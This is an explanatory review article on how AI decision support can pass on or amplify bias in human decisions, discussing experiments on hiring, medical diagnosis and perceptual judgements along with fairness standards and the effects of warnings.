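# How AI support can pass on or amplify bias in human decisions, and how evaluation can detect it

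## When is a decision made with AI support biased?

AI support is a recommendation, score, explanation or chat answer that a computer system shows to a person who then makes the final decision. Doctors use it to read scans, judges to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, banks to assess borrowers and employers to sort job applications. The final decision can be biased because the AI is biased, because the person is biased, or because of how the person uses the AI's output.

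Suppose a recruiter has 200 applications for one accounting post. A program reads the CVs, scores each applicant out of 100 and puts the top 20 on a shortlist. The recruiter reads those 20 files with the scores beside them and invites six people to interview, and a manager hires one. Hiring is a series of such decisions, from finding applicants to making the offer, and an applicant can lose out at any of them (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, *Michael is better than Mehmet*, 2024). Many commercial hiring tools are used at the screening stage, which eliminates the most applicants.

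Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe such decisions as a chain in which an algorithm produces a recommendation, a decision-maker sees it and decides, and the outcome affects somebody else, here the applicant. They assume that the recommendation can affect that other person only through the decision-maker's decision. This is reasonable for a doctor who examines every patient and sometimes gets an alert. It is less reasonable for a shortlist, because the recruiter never opens the 180 files below the cut. The program has in practice decided alone for those applicants, and the recruiter cannot correct its mistakes about them by reading the other 20 files carefully. Experiments in which participants see every candidate and can change every score therefore give people more opportunity to correct the program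 than many employers do.

### Three meanings of "bias"

With or without the program, the recruiter will sometimes give a good applicant too low a mark or a weak one too high a mark. Over many applications, such random errors roughly cancel. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes bias as a systematic distortion, whereas random error "balances out on the average". If the recruiter marks down everyone with a gap in their employment history, and such gaps have no bearing on the job, the error will not average out over another thousand applications, but it will become easier to see.

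Research on AI support uses the word in at least three senses, and they are easy to run together.

In the broadest sense, a decision is biased when it reflects a systematic error in judgement, a lean towards one kind of answer. This bias can be present even when accuracy is good. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a web experiment with 290 people that compared an AI that gave recommendations with a design built around hypotheses. Performance was identical, but participants who received recommendations demanded less evidence before reaching a judgement, and their errors shifted accordingly. This kind of bias concerns how much evidence people ask for, regardless of whom they are judging.

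Psychologists also use "bias" for a habit of thought that leads people away from rational judgement. The most common example in this field is anchoring. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes how the AI's decision becomes an anchor that skews the person's perception and limits the search for alternatives. A recruiter who sees a score of 87 before opening a CV may read it looking for reasons for that score. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) mathematically models a similar situation, in which an algorithm narrows a set of items to a few and a human picks one. If the human anchors on the algorithm's ordering, the pair does much worse at finding the best item, though this result doesn't cover who gets picked.

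In public debate, bias usually means the unequal treatment of social groups. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach separate prejudice (an attitude towards a group) and stereotypes (beliefs about its members) from discrimination, which is behaviour. Schwartz and colleagues explain that US courts also distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating an individual less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others. To measure unequal treatment, researchers start with a group gap, which is the difference between two groups in how often people select their members or judge them correctly.

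A finding about one kind of bias may not hold for another. If recruiters anchor on scores that are too low for women, the result is a group gap, but if the scores are merely noisy, anchoring leads to worse hires of both sexes and perhaps no gap. A recruiter who dislikes foreign names can also create a gap without any anchoring. These differences matter for reading the evidence because much of it comes from medicine, including 149 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed. The clinical studies that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?* mostly measure detected cancers, detected polyps and diagnostic scores. When such a study finds that doctors copy wrong advice, this is important evidence about reliance, but it shows unequal care only if wrong advice is more common for one group of patients or doctors copy it more readily for that group.

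### What can happen to a bias in joint work

Suppose the program favours men. The recruiter may pass this bias on. An inherited bias is a bias of the AI that appears in the user's decisions, either while the AI is in use or after it is removed. The recruiter may instead reduce the bias by overruling some of the biased scores, or amplify it. The recruiter may also add a bias that the program lacks, such as one against older applicants.

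Saying that AI support amplified bias requires a benchmark. Two obvious ones are what the person would have decided unaided and what the AI recommends on its own, and they can give opposite answers. The table below uses invented figures, each showing how many percentage points higher the selection rate is for men than for women.

| Recruiter unaided | AI alone | Recruiter with AI | Against the unaided recruiter | Against the AI alone |
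|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10 | amplified | matched in full |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | amplified | damped |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | amplified | amplified |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | damped | amplified |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | unchanged | added by the recruiter |

In the row with an AI gap of 10 and a final gap of 7, a critic can correctly say that the program nearly doubled the recruiter's bias, from 4 points to 7. The employer can correctly reply that the recruiter removed almost a third of the program's bias. A study that reports only the final gap supports neither claim. It also can't show that the recruiter inherited bias from the program, since the recruiter might have had a gap of 7 without it.

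Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, use "amplify" to mean making people more biased than they are unaided. Across experiments with 1,401 participants, interaction with AI increased people's own biases. They also tested a separate question, whether interaction with AI increases bias more than interaction with other people does, and found that it did.

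*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term "compound human-AI bias" rather than "amplification" because human and AI biases may interact in other ways, and may even cancel out. For example, if a recruiter favours women by 4 points and a program favours men by 4 points, their combined decisions could show no gap, though both are biased. A gap could then appear if the recruiter were replaced or the program updated.

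### Automation bias and selective adherence

How much of the AI's bias reaches the final decision depends on how thoroughly people check its output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even when the advice is wrong. Its two forms are commission errors and omission errors. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice, as when the recruiter invites an applicant with a score of 91 whose CV shows no accounting qualification. In an omission error, the person misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, if a program that marks suspicious references has marked none, the recruiter may stop reading references.

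*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that measured the two forms separately, against a control condition with no decision support. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the system failed to raise an alert than when they had no system, because people treat a missing alert as a sign that all is well. They also acted on false alerts. The same can happen in image reading. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers in which, for cancers that the AI had missed, median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI support. Because the study had only ten readers and a test set deliberately enriched with errors, the result is more a warning than an estimate of the effect in the clinic.

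People can also rely too little on AI advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when the evidence shows that it is more accurate than human judgement. Complex tasks and time pressure may push people towards over-reliance, while being socially accountable for a decision reduces it. A recruiter who ignores the program altogether goes back to unaided decisions, with whatever bias those contain.

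Automation bias alone passes on the AI's bias evenly across groups. A recruiter who accepts every recommendation reproduces the AI's gap between groups exactly. In selective adherence, by contrast, people follow the same advice more readily for one group than for another, or when it fits what they already believe. As Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach recount, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias in their experiments, yet participants relied on an algorithm's negative advice significantly more when it concerned a member of a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. An average rate of agreement with the AI would not show this difference. A recruiter who accepts 60% of recommendations overall may accept 80% of the rejections for one group and 40% for the other.

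### Equal selection and equal errors

Two standards are commonly used to judge whether a gap between groups is unfair. Equal selection rates require the same share of each group to be selected, so if the recruiter interviews one in ten of the men, one in ten of the women should also get an interview. Equal error rates require that suitable men and women are equally likely to be turned away, and that unsuitable men and women are equally likely to get an interview.

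The standards conflict when the groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of each group that is suitable. Suppose half of one group of applicants holds the required qualification, a quarter of the other does, and a recruiter invites all the qualified applicants and no others. The error rate is zero for both groups, but the first group's selection rate is twice the second's. To equalise the selection rates, the recruiter would have to turn away qualified people from the first group or invite unqualified people from the second, which would make the error rates unequal.

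A related conflict arose in the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. Critics showed that it more often wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk and white defendants as lower-risk. Equal error rates across groups are one reasonable demand of a fair score. Another is calibration, which requires that about 60% of the people with an estimated risk of 60% go on to reoffend. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) showed that no score can meet both demands, except in special cases such as when both groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect. If recorded reoffending is more common in one group, accurate scores put more of that group in the high-risk band, including more of those who will not reoffend.

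Choosing between these standards is therefore a moral and legal matter. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) states that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that a score that satisfies a given criterion can still produce disparate impact depending on how and where people use it.

Base rates also come from records, which may themselves be biased. Sánchez recounts an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a US health algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less money goes to Black patients than to others who are equally ill, the algorithm identified too few Black patients for extra care, even though it predicted spending accurately. Its errors would have looked acceptable if checked against the spending records. Equal error rates are meaningful only if the measure of who was really ill, or really suitable, is sound.

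### Why an audit of the AI alone is not enough

Most tests of AI bias leave the user out. For example, researchers give a model CVs that differ only in the name and compare the results. Such audits can find large effects. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites work by Wilson and Caliskan in which AI models preferred CVs with White-associated names over those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests. That gives employers good reason to worry, but the figure measures only the models' recommendations. It would be the same whether recruiters overruled many of them, accepted them all, or followed them mainly when they went against Black applicants.

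An audit of an AI system alone, whether or not it finds bias, does not settle whether the decisions people make with the system's support are biased. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that advice from an AI that used neither gender nor nationality reduced the gender bias in professionals' final choices but left a nationality bias in place.

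The way an AI presents its advice can also bias a decision. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) observes that existing benchmarks comprehensively cover the biases in a language model's own reasoning but do not measure the biases its presentation may induce in users. Two programs with identical scores on these benchmarks could leave recruiters with different impressions if one opens each summary with the applicant's weaknesses.

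A model's accuracy does not necessarily transfer to its users either. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, the language model GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. The doctors gained little from the model's skill, so there is no reason to assume that users take on all of a model's bias. They may still take on some of it, because a doctor can disregard good advice on one case and follow bad advice on the next.

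The audit is still worth doing. It measures the bias that the recruiter could inherit from the AI. It also comes close to measuring the decision itself for the 180 applicants below the recruiter's cut, because no human looks at them. For the 20 on the shortlist, the evidence has to come from comparing the recruiter's choices with choices made without AI support on similar files.

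## How does an AI's bias become the user's own?

People who work with a biased AI can start to make its errors themselves, even on cases where they have not seen its answer. A recruiter who has spent months using a program that scores women too low might also mark women down on files the program never scored. Switching the program off would then leave some of the bias in place, and comparing the recruiter's choices with and without the scores would understate the program's effect.

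The experiments on this effect use simulated tasks, and most concern systematic errors in judging faces, dots or coloured cells. Only one of the experiments described below concerns bias between groups of people.

### From a tilt of 3 points to one of 15

Glickman and Sharot started from a slight human bias. Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second per array, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The faces were blends, ranked from 1 (fully sad) to 50 (fully happy). Every array had a mirror version in which, for example, a face ranked 21 became one ranked 30, so exactly half the arrays were more sad. Participants called 53% of them more sad. Much of this bias came from the first quarter of the task, when they called 57% more sad. The figure then fell to about 52% without any help.

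The researchers next trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 human answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. The network classified 65% of them as more sad, when the true share was half, so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15.

This happens because training rewards a network for matching its labels. If 60 people in 100 would call an array sad, a network that always answers "sad" for such arrays matches 60% of the human answers. A network that copies the human proportions by answering "sad" at random 60% of the time matches only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The most accurate policy is therefore to always give the majority answer.

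Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of 100 arrays are clear, half of those 70 are sad, and everyone classifies them correctly. People call the other 30, which are borderline, sad 60% of the time. They then answer "sad" for 53% of the whole set (35 + 18), while a network that gives the majority answer on every borderline array does so for 65% (35 + 30). The real participants made far more mistakes, but their tendency to answer "sad" becomes a fixed answer in the same way.

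In the extreme case, where the labels are unrelated to the pictures and 53% of them are "sad", a network can do no better than always answer "sad", which turns a tilt of 3 points into one of 50. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on four kinds of labels. In the table, tilt is the number of percentage points by which the share of "more sad" answers exceeds the true 50%, and accuracy is agreement with the true answers.

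| Labels used for training | Accuracy of the labels | Tilt of the labels | Accuracy of the network | Tilt of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| True answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight tilt | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The labels in the second and fourth rows have the same bias and differ only in noise, which is good evidence that noise drives the amplification. The third row is a concern for anyone who tests an AI by its accuracy, because the network was slightly more accurate than the people it learned from but five times as biased.

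The amplification also depends on the network giving a yes-or-no answer. A well-calibrated system that displayed "53% likely to be sad" for every uninformative array would pass on a bias of only 3 percentage points. Many tools turn probabilities into a label, an alert or a place on a shortlist, and the faces result suggests that these tools could amplify bias too.

Language models seem to exaggerate human biases too. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) states that studies typically find larger effects in these models' outputs than in the training data or the people who wrote it. The paper adds that models can also show biases with no obvious source in the data, such as a preference for text written by other language models. Noisy labels are one cause of amplification, and language models may well amplify bias for other reasons.

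### What the next users learned

Fifty new people first did 150 trials alone and called 49.9% of the arrays more sad, so they had no bias at the start. They then did 300 trials with the biased network. In each, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could then change their own. They changed 33% of the answers that differed from the network's and almost none of those that matched. In a separate test with no partner, people changed about 4% of their answers.

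Changing an answer after seeing the network's is copying. To test whether people had learned the bias, Glickman and Sharot looked at the first answer on each trial, which participants gave before they saw the network's response to that array. Over the whole session, participants called 56.3% of arrays more sad. The figure rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last, when their bias was about three-quarters as large as the network's.

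These participants had no measurable bias by the end of their time alone, so it is more exact to say that they inherited a bias than that AI made their initial bias larger, as the paper describes it. "Amplification" fits the comparison with the original 50 participants, whose answers tilted by 3 points. With the network, the new participants' answers tilted by 6 points, rising to 11 by the last block. The researchers ran this sequence only once and did not retrain the network on the new users' answers. The "snowball effect" they describe is therefore a projection, though a plausible one, because the new answers were more tilted than the old.

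A parallel version of the experiment tested whether people would learn the same bias from each other. In it, 50 people studied the first group's answers and then judged ten new arrays each. They called 54.8% of the arrays more sad, which was not reliably different from the first group's 53%. Another 50 people then did the task with a partner whose answers came from this second group, and they learned no detectable bias.

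That comparison is a little uneven, because the human partners had much less bias to pass on than the AI did. Participants' beliefs about whether they were working with a person or an AI could also have affected the results. The researchers therefore ran two more groups of 50, one that saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and one that saw human answers but believed they came from an AI.

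| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Own answers changed after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11% | 0.9 points (within chance) |

When people believed their partner was an AI, they changed about a third of the answers that conflicted with their partner's, whether those answers really came from an AI or from humans. The bias they learned depended more on the answers themselves than on the label. People copied human answers labelled as AI almost as often as they copied the real network's, but learned well under half as much bias from them. A company that counts how often its staff accept an AI's advice could therefore misjudge how much bias they are absorbing.

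The network's answers were more biased than the human ones and also more consistent, since each participant in the human condition saw answers from 50 different people. Glickman and Sharot think that consistency makes an AI easier to learn from. That is reasonable, but comparing these four groups cannot separate the effect of consistency from the effect of stronger bias.

### Learning from accurate, biased and noisy algorithms

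In the faces task, the bias began with people. To study an AI whose bias had another source, the researchers used a task in which participants had no detectable bias at the start. A hundred dots moved across a screen for one second, and 120 people estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. They then did 30 trials with each of three simple algorithms. The first always gave the right answer. The second gave answers that were about 25 percentage points too high on average. The third was noisy, with errors of about the same average size in both directions.

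On every trial, participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to put on the algorithm's answer before they saw it. Since they could not copy that answer, any change in their estimates had to come from earlier trials.

People's average overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7 with the biased algorithm. With the noisy algorithm it was 1.2, which was not reliably different from baseline. The two algorithms were wrong by the same amount, so people seem to pick up errors that consistently go in one direction, not errors in general.

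The two-point learned bias was small compared with the algorithm's 25-point error, but it grew with exposure. When 50 other people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, their learned bias averaged 5 points and was still increasing from block to block. In the main experiment, people's average error was 15.0 points alone and 14.7 with the biased algorithm, so checking only the size of their errors would not have revealed the bias.

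The accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, again in estimates they gave before seeing its answer, and in a longer follow-up with 50 people the improvement averaged 3.6 points. This result matters as much as the harmful ones and helps explain them. Someone who believes an algorithm is better than they are, and never learns the true answers, has good reason to move towards its answers. Glickman and Sharot say that such learning can be perfectly rational. It improves judgement if the algorithm is good and distorts it if the algorithm is biased, and the user may have no way of knowing which is happening.

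Users also can't reliably report how much a biased AI has influenced them. When asked afterwards how far each algorithm had influenced them, participants rated the accurate one as the most influential and the biased one as about as influential as the noisy one. But when the researchers put the learned bias and the learned accuracy on a common scale, they found no difference in how much of each participants had learned.

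An apparent improvement after AI support may need checking. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a diagnostic-learning study by Cabitza and Vicente in which 221 people had worked with one of three kinds of AI support. On 30 later cases without AI, all of which depended on a hidden diagnostic criterion, the group whose support had included feedback after each case scored 56%, while the other two groups scored 48% and 46%. But the right answer to all 30 cases was "yes", and on the other 40 cases the feedback group did slightly worse than the others. It may have learned the criterion, or it may only have become more likely to say yes.

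### A bias about who looks like a financial manager

Glickman and Sharot could measure bias exactly in tasks with dots and sad faces. To study a social judgement, where bias can harm people, they turned to Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that makes images from written descriptions. They asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. By the figures they cite, only 44% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race.

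In each of 100 trials, a hundred participants looked at six real faces, a man and a woman who were white, two who were Asian and two who were Black, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the participants then viewed the AI-generated images of managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, over 100 trials, while the control group viewed abstract fractal patterns. Both groups then repeated the task.

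Participants who saw the AI images chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% after. In the control group, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant and moderate in size, and the same researchers got the same result in a follow-up with a slightly different task. The share for Asian women fell the most, from 20.2% to 17.1%.

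This is a change in a stereotype, which is only indirect evidence of a change in hiring. Participants were guessing strangers' jobs with no CVs and no correct answers, just after seeing 300 pictures labelled with the same job. The comparison with fractals rules out practice or boredom as the cause, but not the possibility that participants took the pictures as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. A control group that saw a balanced set of AI-generated managers would have made the test stricter. Still, the exposure was brief and involved no advice, and many people see AI-generated pictures in this way.

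### After the AI is switched off

All of the learned bias in Glickman and Sharot's faces and dots tasks appeared while participants were still using the AI. Vicente and Matute (2023) removed the AI in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Their participants played clinicians looking for an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome, in pictures of tissue made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. They followed an easy rule, in which a majority of dark cells meant disease for half the participants and a majority of light cells meant disease for the other half. Everyone had to pass a practice round before starting.

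The simulated AI labelled each of 60 samples positive or negative. It was right on 50 and wrong on every sample with 40% dark and 60% light cells. These samples were harder than the rest, but people without AI support got about 94% of them right.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The standard deviation in the AI group was 3.2 errors. On a scale from 0 to 10, a spread that wide suggests that many students made few or no errors while some followed the AI most of the time, so the average describes neither kind of student well.

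The next experiment, with 199 people recruited online, added a second phase without AI. In the first phase, AI users misclassified 35% of the critical samples, compared with 6% in the unassisted group. In the second phase, they still misclassified 18%, compared with 5%. The second phase also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule could not decide and on which the AI had never given advice. Former AI users classified 58% of these in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 43% in the unassisted group.

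In another experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the critical samples wrong with it and 33% wrong without it, a drop too small to be reliable. Those who started alone got 7% wrong, but this rose to 37% when they began using the AI, so doing well on their own for forty trials had not protected them. Four in five participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

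Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for why people kept making errors after the AI's advice stopped. People may have stopped looking closely while the AI was on and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from its answers. The results with the equal samples favour the new rule, since inattention alone should not shift people's answers towards the AI's. The last experiment, where errors hardly fell after the switch, also favours it.

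Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a systematic error of this kind can be described as a shifted threshold. Suppose participants are told that more than 50% dark cells means disease, but the AI labels samples as if the threshold were somewhere between 30% and 40%. A participant who adopts the AI's threshold will call both the 40% samples and the evenly split samples diseased, and will still get all the easier ones right. On this account, people learn to require less evidence and apply that lower standard to whatever comes next, which also explains how a bias can spread to cases on which the AI never gave advice.

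Medical students also kept making the AI's errors after they stopped using it. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 86 first-year and third-year students, half of them with the AI. Once the AI was gone, its former users got 26% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 1% for the control group, according to figures reported by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues. The former users also classified 76% of the equal samples in the AI's direction, compared with 39% for the control group. On the remaining samples, where the AI had been right, they made almost no errors and the control group made about 2%. A shifted threshold would also produce this difference. The disease was invented, so the students had no special skill at spotting it, and the result applies more to trainees learning a new task than to experienced doctors.

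These percentages may not apply to a hospital or a personnel department. The sessions were short, and many participants were paid online volunteers or first-year students whose answers affected no patient. People could also do the tissue task almost perfectly alone, which makes harm from the AI easy to see, but organizations usually buy AI for tasks that people do less well. Vicente and colleagues also didn't tell their students whether their answers were right. Someone who learns within a week that a diagnosis was wrong has a chance to unlearn the bias. A recruiter rarely has that chance, because rejected applicants go elsewhere and nobody finds out how they would have done in the job.

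Similar learning has been reported at least once in a workplace. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a single case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. The case did not involve a planted bias.

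How long the effect lasts is unknown. In the tissue experiments, participants took the test without AI directly after working with it, and Glickman and Sharot also leave the question to further research. Estimating what happens to people when an AI is withdrawn requires a study designed to measure it.

The closest evidence on how long an AI's influence lasts comes from AI that changed people's minds openly. Corbett and Tangen had 375 people who each strongly believed a misconception about psychology either discuss it with an AI that argued against it, read a textbook correction, or chat with an AI about something neutral. In a reanalysis of the data by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, the people whose AI had argued with them scored 37 points lower than the neutral group on a 0 to 100 scale of belief straight afterwards, 30 points lower after ten days and 21 points lower after two months. Roughly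 half of the narrowing came from the neutral group, whose own belief weakened over time. So a short conversation with an AI can affect beliefs for at least two months. But the AI gave these participants reasons, on a subject they already had views about, and moved them towards the truth. A bias picked up from a series of unexplained labels could fade much sooner, or it could last longer in a job where the AI reinforces it every day.

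### Do warnings help?

If people absorb a bias because they think the AI is reliable, telling them that it makes mistakes might reduce the harm. Vicente and Matute tested this in 2026 with the same tissue task. In one experiment, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and a third group read nothing about accuracy. The true error rate was 17%. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased.

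The table shows the share of critical samples that each group got wrong. The figures for experiment 2 are averages across its two versions, one in which the AI raised false alarms and one in which it missed cases of the disease.

| Experiment | What participants read about AI error | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
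| 1 | Nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 online) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | Nothing | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 online) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | Nothing | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI support | 4% | 6% |

In every comparison, people who had read about the AI's mistakes made fewer errors, but not all of the differences were statistically reliable. Vicente and Matute conclude from experiment 1 that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, but the groups that read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ reliably. The "20% wrong" group did better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the work with the AI, and the three groups did not differ reliably once they worked without the AI. It is a sensible guess that stating the error rate works better, but it still needs a larger test.

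Experiment 2 gives the best evidence that a warning helps, because warned participants made about half as many errors as unwarned ones, both while using the AI and afterwards. When Experiment 3 repeated the test with new participants, the benefit during use almost vanished. Warned people got 32% of the critical samples wrong with the AI, eight times the rate of people who worked without one. After the AI was removed, the unwarned group still made reliably more errors than people who had never had it (24% against 6%), which confirmed that the bias persists. The warned group was not reliably worse than people who had never had the AI, and the researchers interpret this as protection against inheriting the bias. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other, so this protection is possible but not established.

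None of the warnings reliably changed how people classified the samples with equal numbers of cells. Believing that the AI makes mistakes does not seem to be enough to stop people from following its bad advice. In experiment 1, the uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true rate than either of the other groups' estimates, but they still followed its bad advice most often.

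A warning is easy to add and did no visible harm in experiment 1, where participants who had read one classified the other samples as well as everyone else. But Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which people who read a warning about bias trusted a fair model less. The warnings in these three experiments covered only how often an AI errs, or that it can err. The AI erred on a single kind of sample, and participants would have known which samples to check if a warning had named that kind.

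## Do people choosing between job candidates correct a biased AI or copy it?

In the tissue experiments, people could find the right answer for almost every sample on their own, but several applicants may suit a job equally well, so a recruiter can follow a biased recommendation without making a visible mistake. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, planted a racial bias in hiring recommendations, and participants copied it closely. In other experiments, people partly corrected a biased AI or mostly ignored it. Recruiters at one Swedish company introduced an ethnic gap that the algorithm's list did not have.

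### Three places for four good candidates

Wilson and colleagues recruited online volunteers in the United States and analysed 1,526 hiring tasks that 528 of them completed. In each task, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version of the experiment. The fifth served as an attention check because his experience was in a different line of work. The researchers discarded the 15% of tasks in which participants chose him.

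The jobs came from 16 occupations. Eight, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and the researchers call these high-status. The eight they call low-status, such as housekeeper and usher, paid $30,000 to $35,000.

The test required the four qualified candidates to be equally good. The researchers used ChatGPT to write eight work histories for each occupation, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. Each history received only about five ratings, so the match is approximate. The researchers then added male names and affiliations, such as a post in a Black or Asian student union, to indicate each candidate's race.

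With three places and two qualified candidates from each group, anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often participants gave White candidates the majority of places. A participant with no racial preference would do so about half the time.

Everyone did the first task without AI. They then did three more in random order, with AI recommendations that were even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. The even-handed AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate, while the severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

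The researchers based the moderate level of bias on three real language models, which ranked résumés by how closely their text matched a job description. For high-status jobs, White candidates took 84% of the places in the top 10% when they competed with Black candidates, 77% with Asian candidates and 61% with Hispanic candidates. The simulated AI favoured White candidates at the same rates. For other participants, the researchers reversed the rates to test whether people also follow a bias against White candidates.

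### Close copying, with some resistance to severe bias

The table gives the share of recommendations that favoured White candidates, averaged over the three racial comparisons, and the estimated probability that participants chose mostly White candidates.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
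| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 76.5% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 23.5% | 23% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

The AI greatly amplified bias compared with unaided choices, from almost none to a strong preference for whichever group it favoured. Participants' choices were about as biased as the AI's recommendations when the AI's bias was moderate, and slightly less biased when it was severe. They could not have amplified the severe bias, because the AI favoured one group every time. They could have exceeded the moderate bias, but in high-status jobs they ended up within about a point of it.

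Each group always got at least one of the three interview places, so the 90% is how often the third place went to a White candidate, not White candidates' share of all interviews. At that rate, each White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each non-White candidate has a 55% chance. The gap between the groups is 40 percentage points, compared with less than one point without AI.

The experiment's design made it easy to copy the AI. Participants had to choose three of four equally good candidates, so they needed a tie-breaker, and the recommendation was a convenient one. Following it never meant choosing a weaker candidate, so the experiment does not show whether participants would have rejected a better Black candidate for a weaker White one. They also couldn't choose a balanced list, as a recruiter with four interview slots could, so even a slight influence from the recommendation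 could decide which group got the extra place. And because they saw only three sets of recommendations, they had little chance to notice a pattern that a recruiter might see after a month.

Participants may also have matched the AI less closely than Wilson and colleagues infer. They infer very close adherence at the moderate level of bias because they found no statistically significant difference between participants and the AI, but this does not prove that the two rates are equal. In high-status jobs, even the drop from 49% with even-handed advice to 25% with moderate bias against White candidates was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The same caution applies to the finding that people had no racial preference without AI. In low-status jobs, they chose mostly White candidates 41% of the time unaided and 54% with even-handed advice, which was also not a significant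 difference. The evidence that people followed the severe bias is much stronger, because those shifts were large, statistically clear and present in both directions.

### Experience, distrust and the implicit association test

The researchers also looked for traits that might explain who copied the AI. They started with a statistical model containing many possible predictors and removed those that did not improve its fit, including hiring experience, familiarity with AI in hiring, and stated beliefs about race and status. They therefore found no evidence that experience helps people avoid copying the AI. But this is a weak test of what seasoned recruiters would do, because the analysis was exploratory and the volunteers most often reported "a small amount" of hiring experience.

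People's opinions of the AI mattered, but even those who disliked its advice were influenced by it. When the AI was severely biased against White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated its advice as poor were still about 45 points less likely to choose mostly White candidates than they were without AI.

Among people who called the advice unimportant, a severe bias that fitted common stereotypes moved choices by only 4 points on average. In this condition, the AI recommended White candidates for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones. A severe bias in the opposite direction moved choices by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise familiar stereotypes more easily. If so, training that covers only well-known stereotypes would leave people open to unfamiliar biases. Their explanation is plausible, but participants gave their opinions after the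 tasks, so some may have called the advice unimportant because they had just ignored it.

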